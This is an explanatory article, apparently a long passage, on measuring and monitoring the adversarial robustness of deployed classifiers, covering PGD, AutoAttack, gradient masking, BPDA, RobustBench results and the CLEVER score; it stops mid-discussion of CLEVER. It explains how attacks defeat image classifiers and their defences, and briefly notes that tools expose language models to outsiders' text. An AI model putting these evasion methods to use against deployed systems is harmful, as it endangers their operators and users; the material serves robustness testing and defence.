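# Measuring, explaining and monitoring the adversarial robustness of deployed models

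## Adversarial robustness and why it is measured after deployment

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps working when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. In 2004 researchers showed that adjusted messages could fool the simple statistical spam filters of the time, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method for fooling neural networks, the kind of model behind most image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces this history in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. A robustness figure measured before release goes out of date because developers update the model, its inputs change and people keep finding better attacks.

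A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier, for example, might label a photograph "cat" or "lorry". Developers train it on many images labelled with the correct class, using a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained model computes a score for every class from the pixel values and returns the class with the highest score. Developers then test it on labelled images that they kept out of training. Its clean accuracy is the share of these images that it classifies correctly when nobody is attacking it. If a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 such images right, its clean accuracy is 94%.

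An adversarial example is an input altered or written to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Forbidden outputs matter mostly for language models, which developers train to refuse some requests. An image can be altered so slightly that a person still sees the same object. To find such an alteration, an attacker usually calculates, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. If a pixel has now changed by more than the test allows, the attacker sets it back to the limit, then repeats the calculation on the new image.

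Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods than researchers do. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

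### What a threat model fixes

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants and what the attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a deployed model, it helps to split capabilities into access and a perturbation budget.

An attacker may aim for any wrong answer or for a particular one. A company that scans files for malware may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless, since an attacker gains little from the opposite error.

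An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box, which means knowing everything about it, including its parameters, to black-box, which means knowing little or nothing about how it works. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge of a commercial model, but testers assume the attacker does because a model that resists a fully informed attacker should also resist a less informed one, and the reverse does not follow.

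Access covers what the attacker can interact with. One attacker can send images to a public service and read the answers, while another can only put stickers on a road sign and wait for a camera to film it. According to NIST, recent black-box methods, which rely on the first kind of access, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, measured by a stated distance. A common budget for images is 8/255 per pixel. Computers usually store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change all of an image's numbers at once, each by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range. If brightness is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an altered image x′ is within budget when |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every brightness value xᵢ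 in the original image x.

Under attack at this budget, the invented classifier gets 620 of its 1,000 images right, a robust accuracy of 62%. The attack makes it misclassify 320 images that it had classified correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 98 published models hardened by training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, these models averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at the same budget. The highest robust accuracy was 75.28%. By that standard 62% is respectable, though the classifier still gets more than a third of the images wrong under attack.

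A model's measured robustness changes with the attack budget, sometimes drastically. When Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked one published model, it classified 47.97% of the test images correctly at a budget of 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. The attacker's goal also affects the result. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, warns against directly comparing attack success rates across threat models or objectives.

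A pixel budget also describes most real attackers poorly. Cropping an image, as in the phishing pages, changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets do not match real threats well, but defend them because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Passing the test does not give similar assurance that a model will withstand realistic changes, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one.

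All of this concerns attacks on a finished model in use. Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate problem that needs its own tests.

### Attack, noise and drift

Engineers also call a model "robust" if it copes with noise or drift, neither of which involves an opponent. Noise is random disturbance, such as grain in a dark photograph. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, as when a new camera produces bluer pictures, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, as when a company redefines what counts as a damaged parcel.

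A model can do well on corrupted or unfamiliar images and still have almost no resistance to attack, so tests on such images can miss this weakness. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to handle corrupted images. The model correctly classified 96.56% of ordinary test images and 83.54% of shifted ones, a mixture of images with added noise, blur or fog and images from other collections. Under attack, its accuracy was 1.00%.

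Random disturbances seldom produce a model's worst case, but an attacker deliberately searches for it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

### Why accuracy monitoring misses the problem

Most operators of a deployed model already track its accuracy, but an attack usually does not show up there because attacks tend to be a tiny share of traffic. Suppose the invented classifier handles 100,000 images in a month, ten of them are adversarial, and every attack succeeds. Its accuracy falls from 94.00% to 93.99%.

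Attacks can also be frequent. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. But attackers choose when and how to attack. A month without known attacks may mean only that nobody tried, and a count of known attempts does not measure how the model would fare against a method nobody has used on it yet.

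A deployed model also receives inputs without the correct answers attached, so an operator learns of an error only if somebody checks. In the phishing study, the researchers had to inspect samples by hand, and they looked at those the detector had marked as uncertain, so they would have missed any page that made the detector confidently wrong. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues found little public knowledge of which attacks people actually carry out.

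Even a perfect record of clean accuracy would not show whether a model is robust. Croce and Hein tested a model whose clean accuracy was 93.52%, almost the same as the invented classifier's, and found that its robust accuracy was 0.00%. To find out whether their own model is robust, operators must attack it themselves, using test inputs whose correct answers they know, and count how many it still classifies correctly.

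### Four things that can move the figure

An adversarial robustness test involves a model, test inputs, an attack suite (the attacks the tester runs) and the system around the model. A change in any of them can affect the result.

Developers often retrain and replace deployed models, for example in malware detection, where new threats appear all the time. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) simulated such replacements with seven published image classifiers, using the same 2,000 test images and the same attack method on each. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images became newly vulnerable to attack. In one case, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points while 6.3% of the images became newly vulnerable. That works out at 144 images gained and 126 lost, but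 the average reflects only the net gain of 18. A customer whose images are among the 126 has a less secure product after the update, even though average robustness improved.

The same model may get a very different robustness score when a tester replaces old test images with ones closer to current traffic. In a study by Li and colleagues, one of the strongest classifiers had a robust accuracy of 70.76% on the usual CIFAR-10 test images and 44.49% on images from a shifted distribution. Drift can therefore reduce a deployed model's robustness while its published score stays the same, if the tester keeps using the old images.

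Croce and Hein gave the best-known demonstration of this with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Two follow the step-by-step method described above, a third looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image, and the fourth searches at random and needs no knowledge of the model's internals. The score is the percentage of images that the model classifies correctly under all four attacks, so adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it. They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, and 48 scored lower than their developers had reported. For 13 models, the gap exceeded 10 points. One fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, which may explain small differences but is unlikely to explain a gap of 32 points.

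The earlier attacks had missed a weakness that was already there. Some defences disrupt the calculation an attacker uses to decide which way to shift each pixel, so an attack fails even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. In an extreme case, the model that scored 0.00% appeared to classify 89.48% of the images correctly when tested against only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that scores remain particularly sensitive to how attacks are configured and implemented.

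**The system around the model.** Operators rarely expose a model on its own. They may put a filter in front of it that rejects suspicious images or smooths out fine differences between pixels. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that AutoAttack alters at 8/255. If blocked images counted as failed attacks, adding such a detector would raise the invented classifier's score far above 62% without changing the model. The gain may not last, because an attacker who knows about the detector can look for alterations that get past both the detector and the classifier. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. For language models, the surrounding system includes the operator's standing instructions, or prompt, and any tools the model can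 use. Connecting a model to a web browser, for example, lets strangers put text in front of it.

### Frozen and refreshed attack suites

A frozen attack suite is a set of attacks that the tester keeps unchanged so that results from different dates can be compared. A refreshed suite adds better attacks as they become known. If the suite, the model, the test inputs and the surrounding system all stay the same, the score can change only because some attacks start from random points and some models include a random component. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack five times on models with a random component, the standard deviation of robust accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.85 percentage points. On 1,000 test images, 0.85 points is eight or nine images.

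If the model, system and test inputs have not changed, a larger decline therefore usually means that the tester has added stronger attacks. The model was just as weak at the previous test. The decline still deserves attention, because methods known to testers are often available to attackers too.

A frozen suite becomes outdated, and developers may tune their defences to its attacks. *RobustBench* (2020), the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the 98 models, handles this by scoring every model with AutoAttack and inviting outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks. AutoAttack is still RobustBench's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

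The invented classifier shows how easily these causes get mixed up. Its developers release an update, and the testers refresh their attack suite at the same time. Under attack, the new model classifies 590 of the same 1,000 images correctly, down from 620 for the old model. The new model may be weaker, or it may equally be stronger but have faced attacks that would have pushed the old one below 590. The two totals are not enough to tell which, but running the old suite on the new model and the new suite on the old model would help to separate the effects.

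## Metrics obtained by attacking the model

Attacking a classifier gives a tester two predictions for each test image, one for the original and one for the altered version. The usual metrics come from three counts: the number of test images (N), the number the model classifies correctly before the attack (C), and the number it classifies correctly both before and under attack (S). The invented classifier has N = 1,000, C = 940 and S = 620.

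| Metric | Formula | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | S / N | 620 / 1,000 = 62.0% |
| Adversarial accuracy | S / C | 620 / 940 = 66.0% |
| Attack success rate, among images first classified correctly | (C − S) / C | 320 / 940 = 34.0% |
| Attack success rate, among all images | (C − S) / N | 320 / 1,000 = 32.0% |
| Share of all images wrong under attack | (N − S) / N | 380 / 1,000 = 38.0% |

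Dividing the 320 successful attacks by all 1,000 images gives a success rate of 32.0%, because the 60 images that the model had already misclassified count as failed attacks. Treating every wrong answer under attack as a success gives 38.0%, because those 60 images then count as successful attacks. An attack success rate therefore needs to be reported with its denominator and the attacker's goal. The formulas above assume that any wrong answer counts as a success. If the attacker wants a cat classified as a lorry, an attack that gets it classified as a dog has failed, and the success rate and adversarial accuracy no longer add up to 100%.

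Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by adversarial accuracy (0.94 × 0.66 = 0.62), so an update can lower robust accuracy while raising adversarial accuracy. If a new version classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 610 of those under it, robust accuracy falls from 62.0% to 61.0%, while adversarial accuracy rises from 66.0% to 67.8%. Customers get slightly fewer correct answers under attack, even though the attack causes errors on a smaller share of the images that the model otherwise classifies correctly.

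Testing toolkits and papers name these metrics inconsistently. In HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of an open-source testing library, robust performance covers all samples after the attack, and adversarial performance covers only those that the model first classified correctly. Holistic AI's *Metrics* calls the second measure adversarial accuracy. But *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) uses "adversarial accuracy" for the share of all attacked test images that the model classifies correctly. The invented classifier would score 66% on HEART's adversarial performance and Holistic AI's adversarial accuracy, but 62% on the paper's adversarial accuracy.

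HEART also suggests subtracting either figure from clean accuracy to show how much the attack lowers it. But adversarial accuracy and clean accuracy have different denominators. If an attack never succeeded, the invented classifier would have a clean accuracy of 94% and an adversarial accuracy of 100%, so the subtraction would wrongly show a six-point improvement under attack.

### How projected gradient descent searches

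All these counts depend on how well the tester searches for damaging changes. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), the pixel-by-pixel search outlined earlier, which requires white-box access to the model. It searches for changes that increase the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about an image. A common loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives 0.4, the loss is 0.92.

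The program starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. In each round it calculates the gradient, which has one number for each brightness value in the image. The number is positive if raising that value slightly would increase the loss, and negative if it would decrease it. The program then takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss and moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value, which is called "projection". Testers often run dozens of rounds.

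In symbols, one round is

x⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ = Proj( x⁽ˢ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ˢ⁾, y)) )

where x⁽ˢ⁾ is the image after s rounds, y its correct class, L the loss, ∇L the gradient and α the step size. The sign function discards the size of each gradient number and keeps only its direction. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, writes the step without the sign function, so that brightness values with a larger influence on the loss move further. For a per-pixel budget, testers usually include it.

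A pixel with an original brightness of 120 and a budget of 8 out of 255 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, its value goes to 122, 124, 126 and then 128. The next step would take it to 130, so the program puts it back to 128. If changes elsewhere in the image then make the gradient negative, the value goes down to 126.

Several small steps usually work better than one large one because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current image, and the best direction for a pixel may change once its neighbours have changed. The fast gradient method, an older attack, calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget. It takes less computation than PGD but often misses adversarial examples that PGD finds.

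PGD can also miss adversarial examples. It climbs the loss from its starting point and may stop at a local peak when a higher one exists elsewhere within the budget, so testers restart it from several random points. It can also overshoot if the step size is too large, or run out of iterations before making much progress if the step size is too small.

### Why AutoAttack combines several attacks

The four attacks in AutoAttack have different weaknesses. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the ordinary loss, so it has almost no gradient to follow when the model is extremely confident and p is very close to 1. The other compares the class scores regardless of their scale, so high confidence alone cannot stop it.

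An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so the score depends on how many images are broken by more than one attack. Suppose one attack alone leaves the invented classifier with 680 correct images and another alone leaves it with 650. The first has broken 260 of the original 940 and the second 290. If 230 images are in both groups, the attacks have together broken 320, which leaves 620 correct, or 62%. Averaging the two results would give 66.5%, which is the accuracy against an attacker who picks one method at random and gives up if it fails, but a real attacker can try both.

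The documentation of *RobustBench* contains a small run of this kind on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Under an ordinary PGD attack, a published model classified 29 of them (58%) correctly. A second test used only the two PGD versions from AutoAttack. The model classified 46 images correctly before the attacks, and the first attack caused it to misclassify 19 of those. The second attack ran only on the remaining 27 and caused one more error, leaving 26 of the 50 images correctly classified, a robust accuracy of 52%. Skipping images that the model already misclassifies under an earlier attack saves computing time without changing the result. On the full test set, the same model scores 59.53% with all four attacks, but chance alone can produce a difference that large from the 52% result when the sample has only 50 images.

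### Accuracy at different budgets

A robust accuracy at 8/255 describes one point on a curve. The tester can repeat the attack at a series of budgets and plot accuracy against them. The curve begins at clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and falls as the budget grows. For the invented classifier, suppose the values are these:

| Budget | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
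| Robust accuracy | 94% | 80% | 62% | 41% | 22% |

Two models with the same score at 8/255 can have very different curves. One may lose most of its accuracy at 2/255 and then decline slowly, while the other stays accurate until 7/255 and then drops sharply. Which model is preferable depends on what changes attackers can make in practice.

Several metrics condense the curve into one number by measuring the area under it. McCoppin and colleagues, who worked for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, object that part of this area is worthless. Their example is a machine that reads handwritten addresses for the post. If more than 5% errors cost the business more than the machine saves, nobody will use it at 10% errors or at 50%, and the difference between those two does not matter. Their own metric, expected viable performance, counts the area only up to the budget at which accuracy drops below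 a threshold τ:

EVP = ∫ a(δ) dδ, from δ = 0 to the first budget at which a(δ) < τ

Here a(δ) is the accuracy at budget δ. With τ at 50%, the invented classifier's accuracy counts at 0, 4 and 8 steps and is set to zero at 12 and 16. Adding the areas of the trapezoids between neighbouring budgets gives (94 + 80)/2 × 4 + (80 + 62)/2 × 4 + (62 + 0)/2 × 4 = 756, or 7.56 if accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The last area is approximate because accuracy crosses 50% somewhere between 8 and 12 steps. McCoppin and colleagues recommend closely spaced budgets for this reason, and acknowledge that the extra attacks require much more computation than a single robust accuracy.

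The threshold τ can change which model scores best. McCoppin and colleagues compared versions of one image classifier trained to resist changes of different sizes, measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes). With τ at 70%, a version trained against changes of up to 0.5 scored better than versions trained against larger ones. Training against larger changes made the model more accurate against them, but only where its accuracy was below 70% anyway, and made it less accurate against small changes. A metric based on the whole area would have ranked those versions higher. For users without a threshold of their own, the paper suggests defaults based on the number of classes (75% for two, 25% for ten). A ten-class model that gets three quarters of its inputs wrong is useless for most purposes, so an operator should set τ according to the consequences of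 errors, as the paper advises.

### The smallest change that works

A tester can also measure how much each image must change before the model's prediction does, instead of fixing a budget and counting failures. One way is to move gradually away from the original image with PGD and record the distance at which the predicted class changes. Another attack, DeepFool, treats the boundary between two classes as flat, calculates the shortest route to it, moves there and repeats until the class changes.

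If the search were perfect, these distances would contain the same information as the curve. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose smallest damaging change is larger than ε, counting images the model already gets wrong as distance zero. The invented classifier has 60 images at zero, 320 above zero but within 8/255, and 620 beyond 8/255. Its median distance is therefore more than 8/255, but robust accuracy at that budget does not show how much more.

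The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library of attacks and defences, has a metric of this family called empirical robustness. Holistic AI documents a metric of the same name with this formula:

Empirical robustness = (1/|A|) · Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖, summed over the images i in A

A is the set of images whose predicted class the attack changed, |A| is their number, and the double bars denote the overall size of an image or of a change. A value of 0.02 means successful attacks changed images by an average of 2% of their size. Higher values are supposed to mean a more robust model.

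Because the average covers only successful attacks, it can fall when the model becomes more robust. Suppose the attack succeeds on four images with changes of 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%, for an average of 4%. Developers then improve the model so that the attack no longer succeeds on the last image. The average falls to 2%, as though robustness had halved. If no attack succeeds, the set A is empty and the metric is 0, which a reader could mistake for the worst possible score. The metric also depends on the attack, and mostly reflects the attack's budget if the attack always uses all of it. For regular reports, the median distance over all test images is safer, with images on which the attack failed recorded as "beyond the largest budget tried".

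### Why a measured score is an upper bound

A successful attack produces an altered image within the budget that anyone can check the model misclassifies, but a failed attack shows only that this particular search found nothing. A better search may find adversarial versions of some of the 620 images on which this attack failed, and the 320 successful attacks would still count. The invented classifier's true robust accuracy on these 1,000 images, meaning its accuracy against the best possible attack within the budget, is therefore at most 62% and could be much lower.

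By the same argument, 66.0% is an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy and 34.0% is a lower bound on the true attack success rate. For each image, the smallest change found is at least as large as the smallest change that exists. Empirical robustness is an exception. Each distance in the average is an upper bound, but a better attack may also succeed on hard images with large distances, so it can raise or lower the average. A lower bound on robustness requires a proof, such as one that establishes a certified radius.

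The gap between the measured and the true value is often small when nothing obstructs the testers' attacks. It becomes large with gradient masking, where a model's gradient is useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Suppose developers put a filter in front of the classifier that rounds each brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged and occasionally makes it jump by 16. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays where it started and the model looks robust. An attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, then testing the altered image on the full system. Researchers call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

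Random components can mask gradients too, because the direction that increases the loss on one run may not do so on the next. Training can also mask gradients unintentionally by making a model extremely confident. *RobustBench* excludes the most common causes of masking from its leaderboard with three rules: a model must generally have non-zero gradients, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. *RobustBench* argues that defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder. A company can still run AutoAttack on a deployed system that breaks one of the rules, but the result is less reliable.

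### Checks on the strength of the test

A tester can often detect a weak attack without knowing the model's true robustness, for example by increasing the budget. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can get more than 10% of them right. An effective attack at this budget should bring accuracy close to zero, so if the model still scores 40%, the attack is not working.

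Another check is to search harder. Doubling the number of steps or adding restarts should barely change the result. One defence on RobustBench, which lets only the strongest signals through each layer of the network, had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. One extra restart of a PGD attack and 30 of the random-search attack lowered this to 7.40%, so the standard search had stopped too early. An evaluation designed for this defence measured 0.16% on a different model that used it.

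A tester should also compare attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the model, because one who knows less should never do better than one who knows more. If a less informed attacker beats a white-box attack, which has full access to the model, the white-box attack must be missing some adversarial examples. For example, a model that added a stabilising layer to an existing robust classifier had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. Testers then tried images they had altered to fool the original classifier, without using the new model's gradients. Together with AutoAttack, these images lowered the model's robust accuracy to 64.20%.

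Carlini and colleagues recommend checks like these for any evaluation. The checks take little work compared with the test itself, and anyone reviewing a robustness figure can reasonably ask for all of them. A test that passes them is less likely to be weak, but an attack designed for the specific defence may still find more failures.

### Published defences under stronger attacks

Earlier robustness claims give reason for caution. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers had all claimed resistance to white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, and attacks using BPDA and similar techniques broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two trained the model on adversarial examples, the approach that most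 robust models still use.

Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences. By then the need for adaptive attacks was well known, and most of the developers had tried some. The team still circumvented all thirteen defences, using a different attack for each. This shows that outsiders can break a defence even when its developers have sincerely tried to break it and failed. It does not show what share of published defences would fail, because the team chose these thirteen for being instructive.

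The *RobustBench* leaderboard, which began in the same year, lists each model's AutoAttack score beside the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reported to the project. In spring 2026, its CIFAR-10 table for a budget of 8/255 contained 98 defended models. The two figures were identical for 82 models. Stronger attacks had lowered the accuracy of eleven others by 0.13 percentage points or less, and of the remaining five by between 0.37 and 11.10 points. AutoAttack therefore seems to come close to the best known attack for most models that satisfy the entry rules, although an unchanged figure may also mean that nobody has tried hard to find a stronger attack.

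The leading model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues developed it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by studying how robustness grows with model size and with the amount and quality of training data. According to the leaderboard, they added 300 million synthetic images to the training set. They describe the problem as unsolved because the best robustness on CIFAR-10 barely exceeds 70%, while the best clean accuracy is about 100%. The undefended model at the bottom of the table had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

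The second-ranked model had a higher AutoAttack score than the leader, 75.28%, which was also the highest figure in Bunzel's collection. It adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the model's internal signals, and a PGD attack with BPDA lowered its score to 73.10%. The order of the top two models therefore depends on whether they are ranked by AutoAttack score or by their score after further attacks. The same happened on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes. The RobustBench leader there had 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. A rival had scored 44.78% under AutoAttack before an adapted attack reduced its score to 42.25%. A stronger attack on the leader had lowered its score by only 0.01 points.

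None of the CIFAR-10 entries came from a paper later than 2024, so the table may lag behind unpublished or unsubmitted work. It is also poorly suited to judging models that handle large photographs, because CIFAR images measure only 32 by 32 pixels and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as resolution increases. A high rank does not guarantee good performance in bad weather either. In a demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, *RobustBench* reports 74.4% accuracy for the undefended model and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones, although adversarial training helps on average across all types of corruption.

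### Whether the metrics predict attacks in practice

Meyers goes further and claims that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform under attack in the real world. His evidence is a 2023 study with Tommy Löfstedt and Erik Elmroth, which is included in the thesis. They tested eight kinds of attack against a range of defences, in hundreds of configurations, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each attack used 100 images, and iterative attacks were limited to only ten iterations.

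No defence helped against every attack, and small changes in the settings of an attack or defence sometimes changed the result drastically. The defences also tended to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. This is good evidence against judging a model by its clean accuracy, or by a single attack with a single set of parameters. We can learn little from it about real attackers, because the study included none and used only benchmark images. Showing that a metric predicts poorly would require comparing it with the outcomes of attacks on deployed systems.

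The attacks also did not have comparable budgets. Some changed every pixel slightly, some changed a few pixels by any amount, and one covered up to the whole image with a patch. HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted class, reduced accuracy more often than white-box PGD did. An attacker with less knowledge should not do better under equal conditions, so either the PGD attack was too weak, which is plausible given that it ran for ten iterations, or HopSkipJump was free to make larger changes. The experiment was not designed in a way that could distinguish between these explanations.

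As an alternative to accuracy, Meyers and his co-authors used a failure rate, the number of misclassified images divided by the computing time in seconds. They compared it with the limits that industrial safety standards set for equipment that could kill someone. By their conversion, the strictest limit for equipment in continuous operation is less than one failure in a trillion seconds. Every configuration missed the limits by a wide margin, but so did the models when they were not under attack. For example, a system that classifies 100 images a second and makes one error in 10,000 fails about once every 100 seconds. The failure rate also falls when a model gets slower. In their results, the defences lowered it mainly by taking more time and less by preventing errors.

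They present the failure rate under attack as an upper bound on failures in ordinary use, since dust or a faulty sensor should do less damage than a deliberate attack. They also concede that their attacks are not provably the best possible and may underestimate the failure rate. The two statements cannot both be strictly true. Their figures are lower bounds on the failure rate an attacker could cause, and may or may not exceed the rate in normal operation.

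The thesis is more persuasive about measuring the time and money an attack takes. Robust accuracy does not show whether an attack takes a second or a week. Later papers in the thesis compare the time needed to break a model with the time needed to train it, and report that attackers can spend pennies to break models that cost several dollars to train. HEART similarly recommends reporting how performance varies with the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. A tester who already records when each attack succeeds can add this with almost no extra work.

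### Choosing a metric for repeated tests

Robust accuracy is the best single figure to follow over time. Its denominator stays at 1,000 even when the model changes, so a change of one percentage point always means ten images. However, it also falls when the model gets worse at classifying ordinary images, so clean accuracy should be reported beside it.

Adversarial accuracy separates the effect of the attack from ordinary errors, which helps when an update has changed both. However, its denominator changes with each version of the model, and a developer could raise it by making the model fail on difficult images even without an attack. The attack success rate contains the same information when any wrong answer counts as a success. It is more useful when the attacker has a specific goal, such as getting a scanner to pass malicious files as harmless, and it is probably more familiar to security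 staff.

The accuracy curve can reveal a decline that doesn't show up at a single budget. An update might leave the hypothetical classifier's accuracy at 62% for 8/255 but lower it from 80% to 70% for 4/255, which would matter a great deal if most attackers can make only small changes. Minimal distances are even more sensitive, because the change needed to misclassify an image can shrink over several versions before it reaches 8/255 and affects robust accuracy. Both metrics take more computing time than accuracy at a single budget, and the distances are harder to explain to people outside the field.

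A tester should record which images survived the attack and publish the three counts (1,000, 940 and 620) with the attack and its budget, whatever the headline figure. Readers can then calculate whichever percentage they prefer and compare it with one from a toolkit that uses the same name for a different metric.

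## Metrics that estimate or prove a safe distance

An attack can find an adversarial example at a certain distance from an image, but it can't rule out closer ones. Some metrics estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example without running an attack, but the estimate may be too high. Others prove that no adversarial example lies within a certain distance. The proven distance may be much smaller than the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it is never larger if the proof's assumptions hold.

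Most of these metrics use Euclidean distance, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed an estimate called CLEVER. It starts from the margin, the amount by which the score of the model's top class exceeds the score of a rival class. The rival can't win until the margin has shrunk to zero. If the margin is 3 and can shrink by at most 6 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image by at least 3/6 = 0.5. In general,

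CLEVER(x) = min over rival classes j of min( (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L̂ⱼ , R )

where f_c(x) is the score of the top class for image x, f_j(x) the score of rival j, and L̂ⱼ an estimate of the fastest rate at which the margin changes anywhere within distance R of the image. The score cannot exceed R because the estimate covers nothing further away.

The formula would give a proven distance if it used the exact maximum rate instead of L̂ⱼ. Finding the exact rate would mean checking every point in a space with 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image, or 150,528 for an ImageNet image. Weng and colleagues instead draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, calculate the gradient of the margin at each point and keep the size of the largest gradient in each batch. The sample probably misses the steepest point, so they fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which is used in extreme-value statistics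 to model maxima, to the 500 batch maxima. The fitted distribution has a finite upper end, which they use as L̂ⱼ.

Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat a score of 7.0 for "cat", 4.0 for "dog" and 1.0 for "lorry". For "dog", the margin is 3.0, the largest sampled gradient is 5.7 and the fitted curve ends at 6.0, so the estimated distance is 3.0/6.0 = 0.5. For "lorry", the margin is 6.0 and the curve ends at 15, so the estimated distance is 6.0/15 = 0.4, which makes "lorry" the easier target despite its lower score. If these are the only classes, the CLEVER score is the smaller distance, 0.4.

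Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances at which attacks succeeded on 100 ImageNet images. For ResNet-50, a common image network, the average score was 0.30 when the attacker aimed for a randomly chosen class, and the strongest attack needed an average distance of 0.65. But on another network, Inception-v3, the score was higher than the successful attack's distance for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. Those scores were certainly too high, though usually only slightly, and a better attack might have revealed more overestimates. With distance measured per pixel, the scores never exceeded the attack distances. But they were only about a sixth of the attack distance on ResNet-50, too low to give much information about where the nearest adversarial example was.

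### The dispute about CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In his counterexample, a staircase function rounds each brightness value to one of 255 levels before the input reaches an ordinary, undefended network. The rounding masks the gradients, so nearly all the gradients CLEVER samples are zero, even though the network is as easy to fool as before. The estimated rate is therefore also zero, and CLEVER returns its maximum, R.

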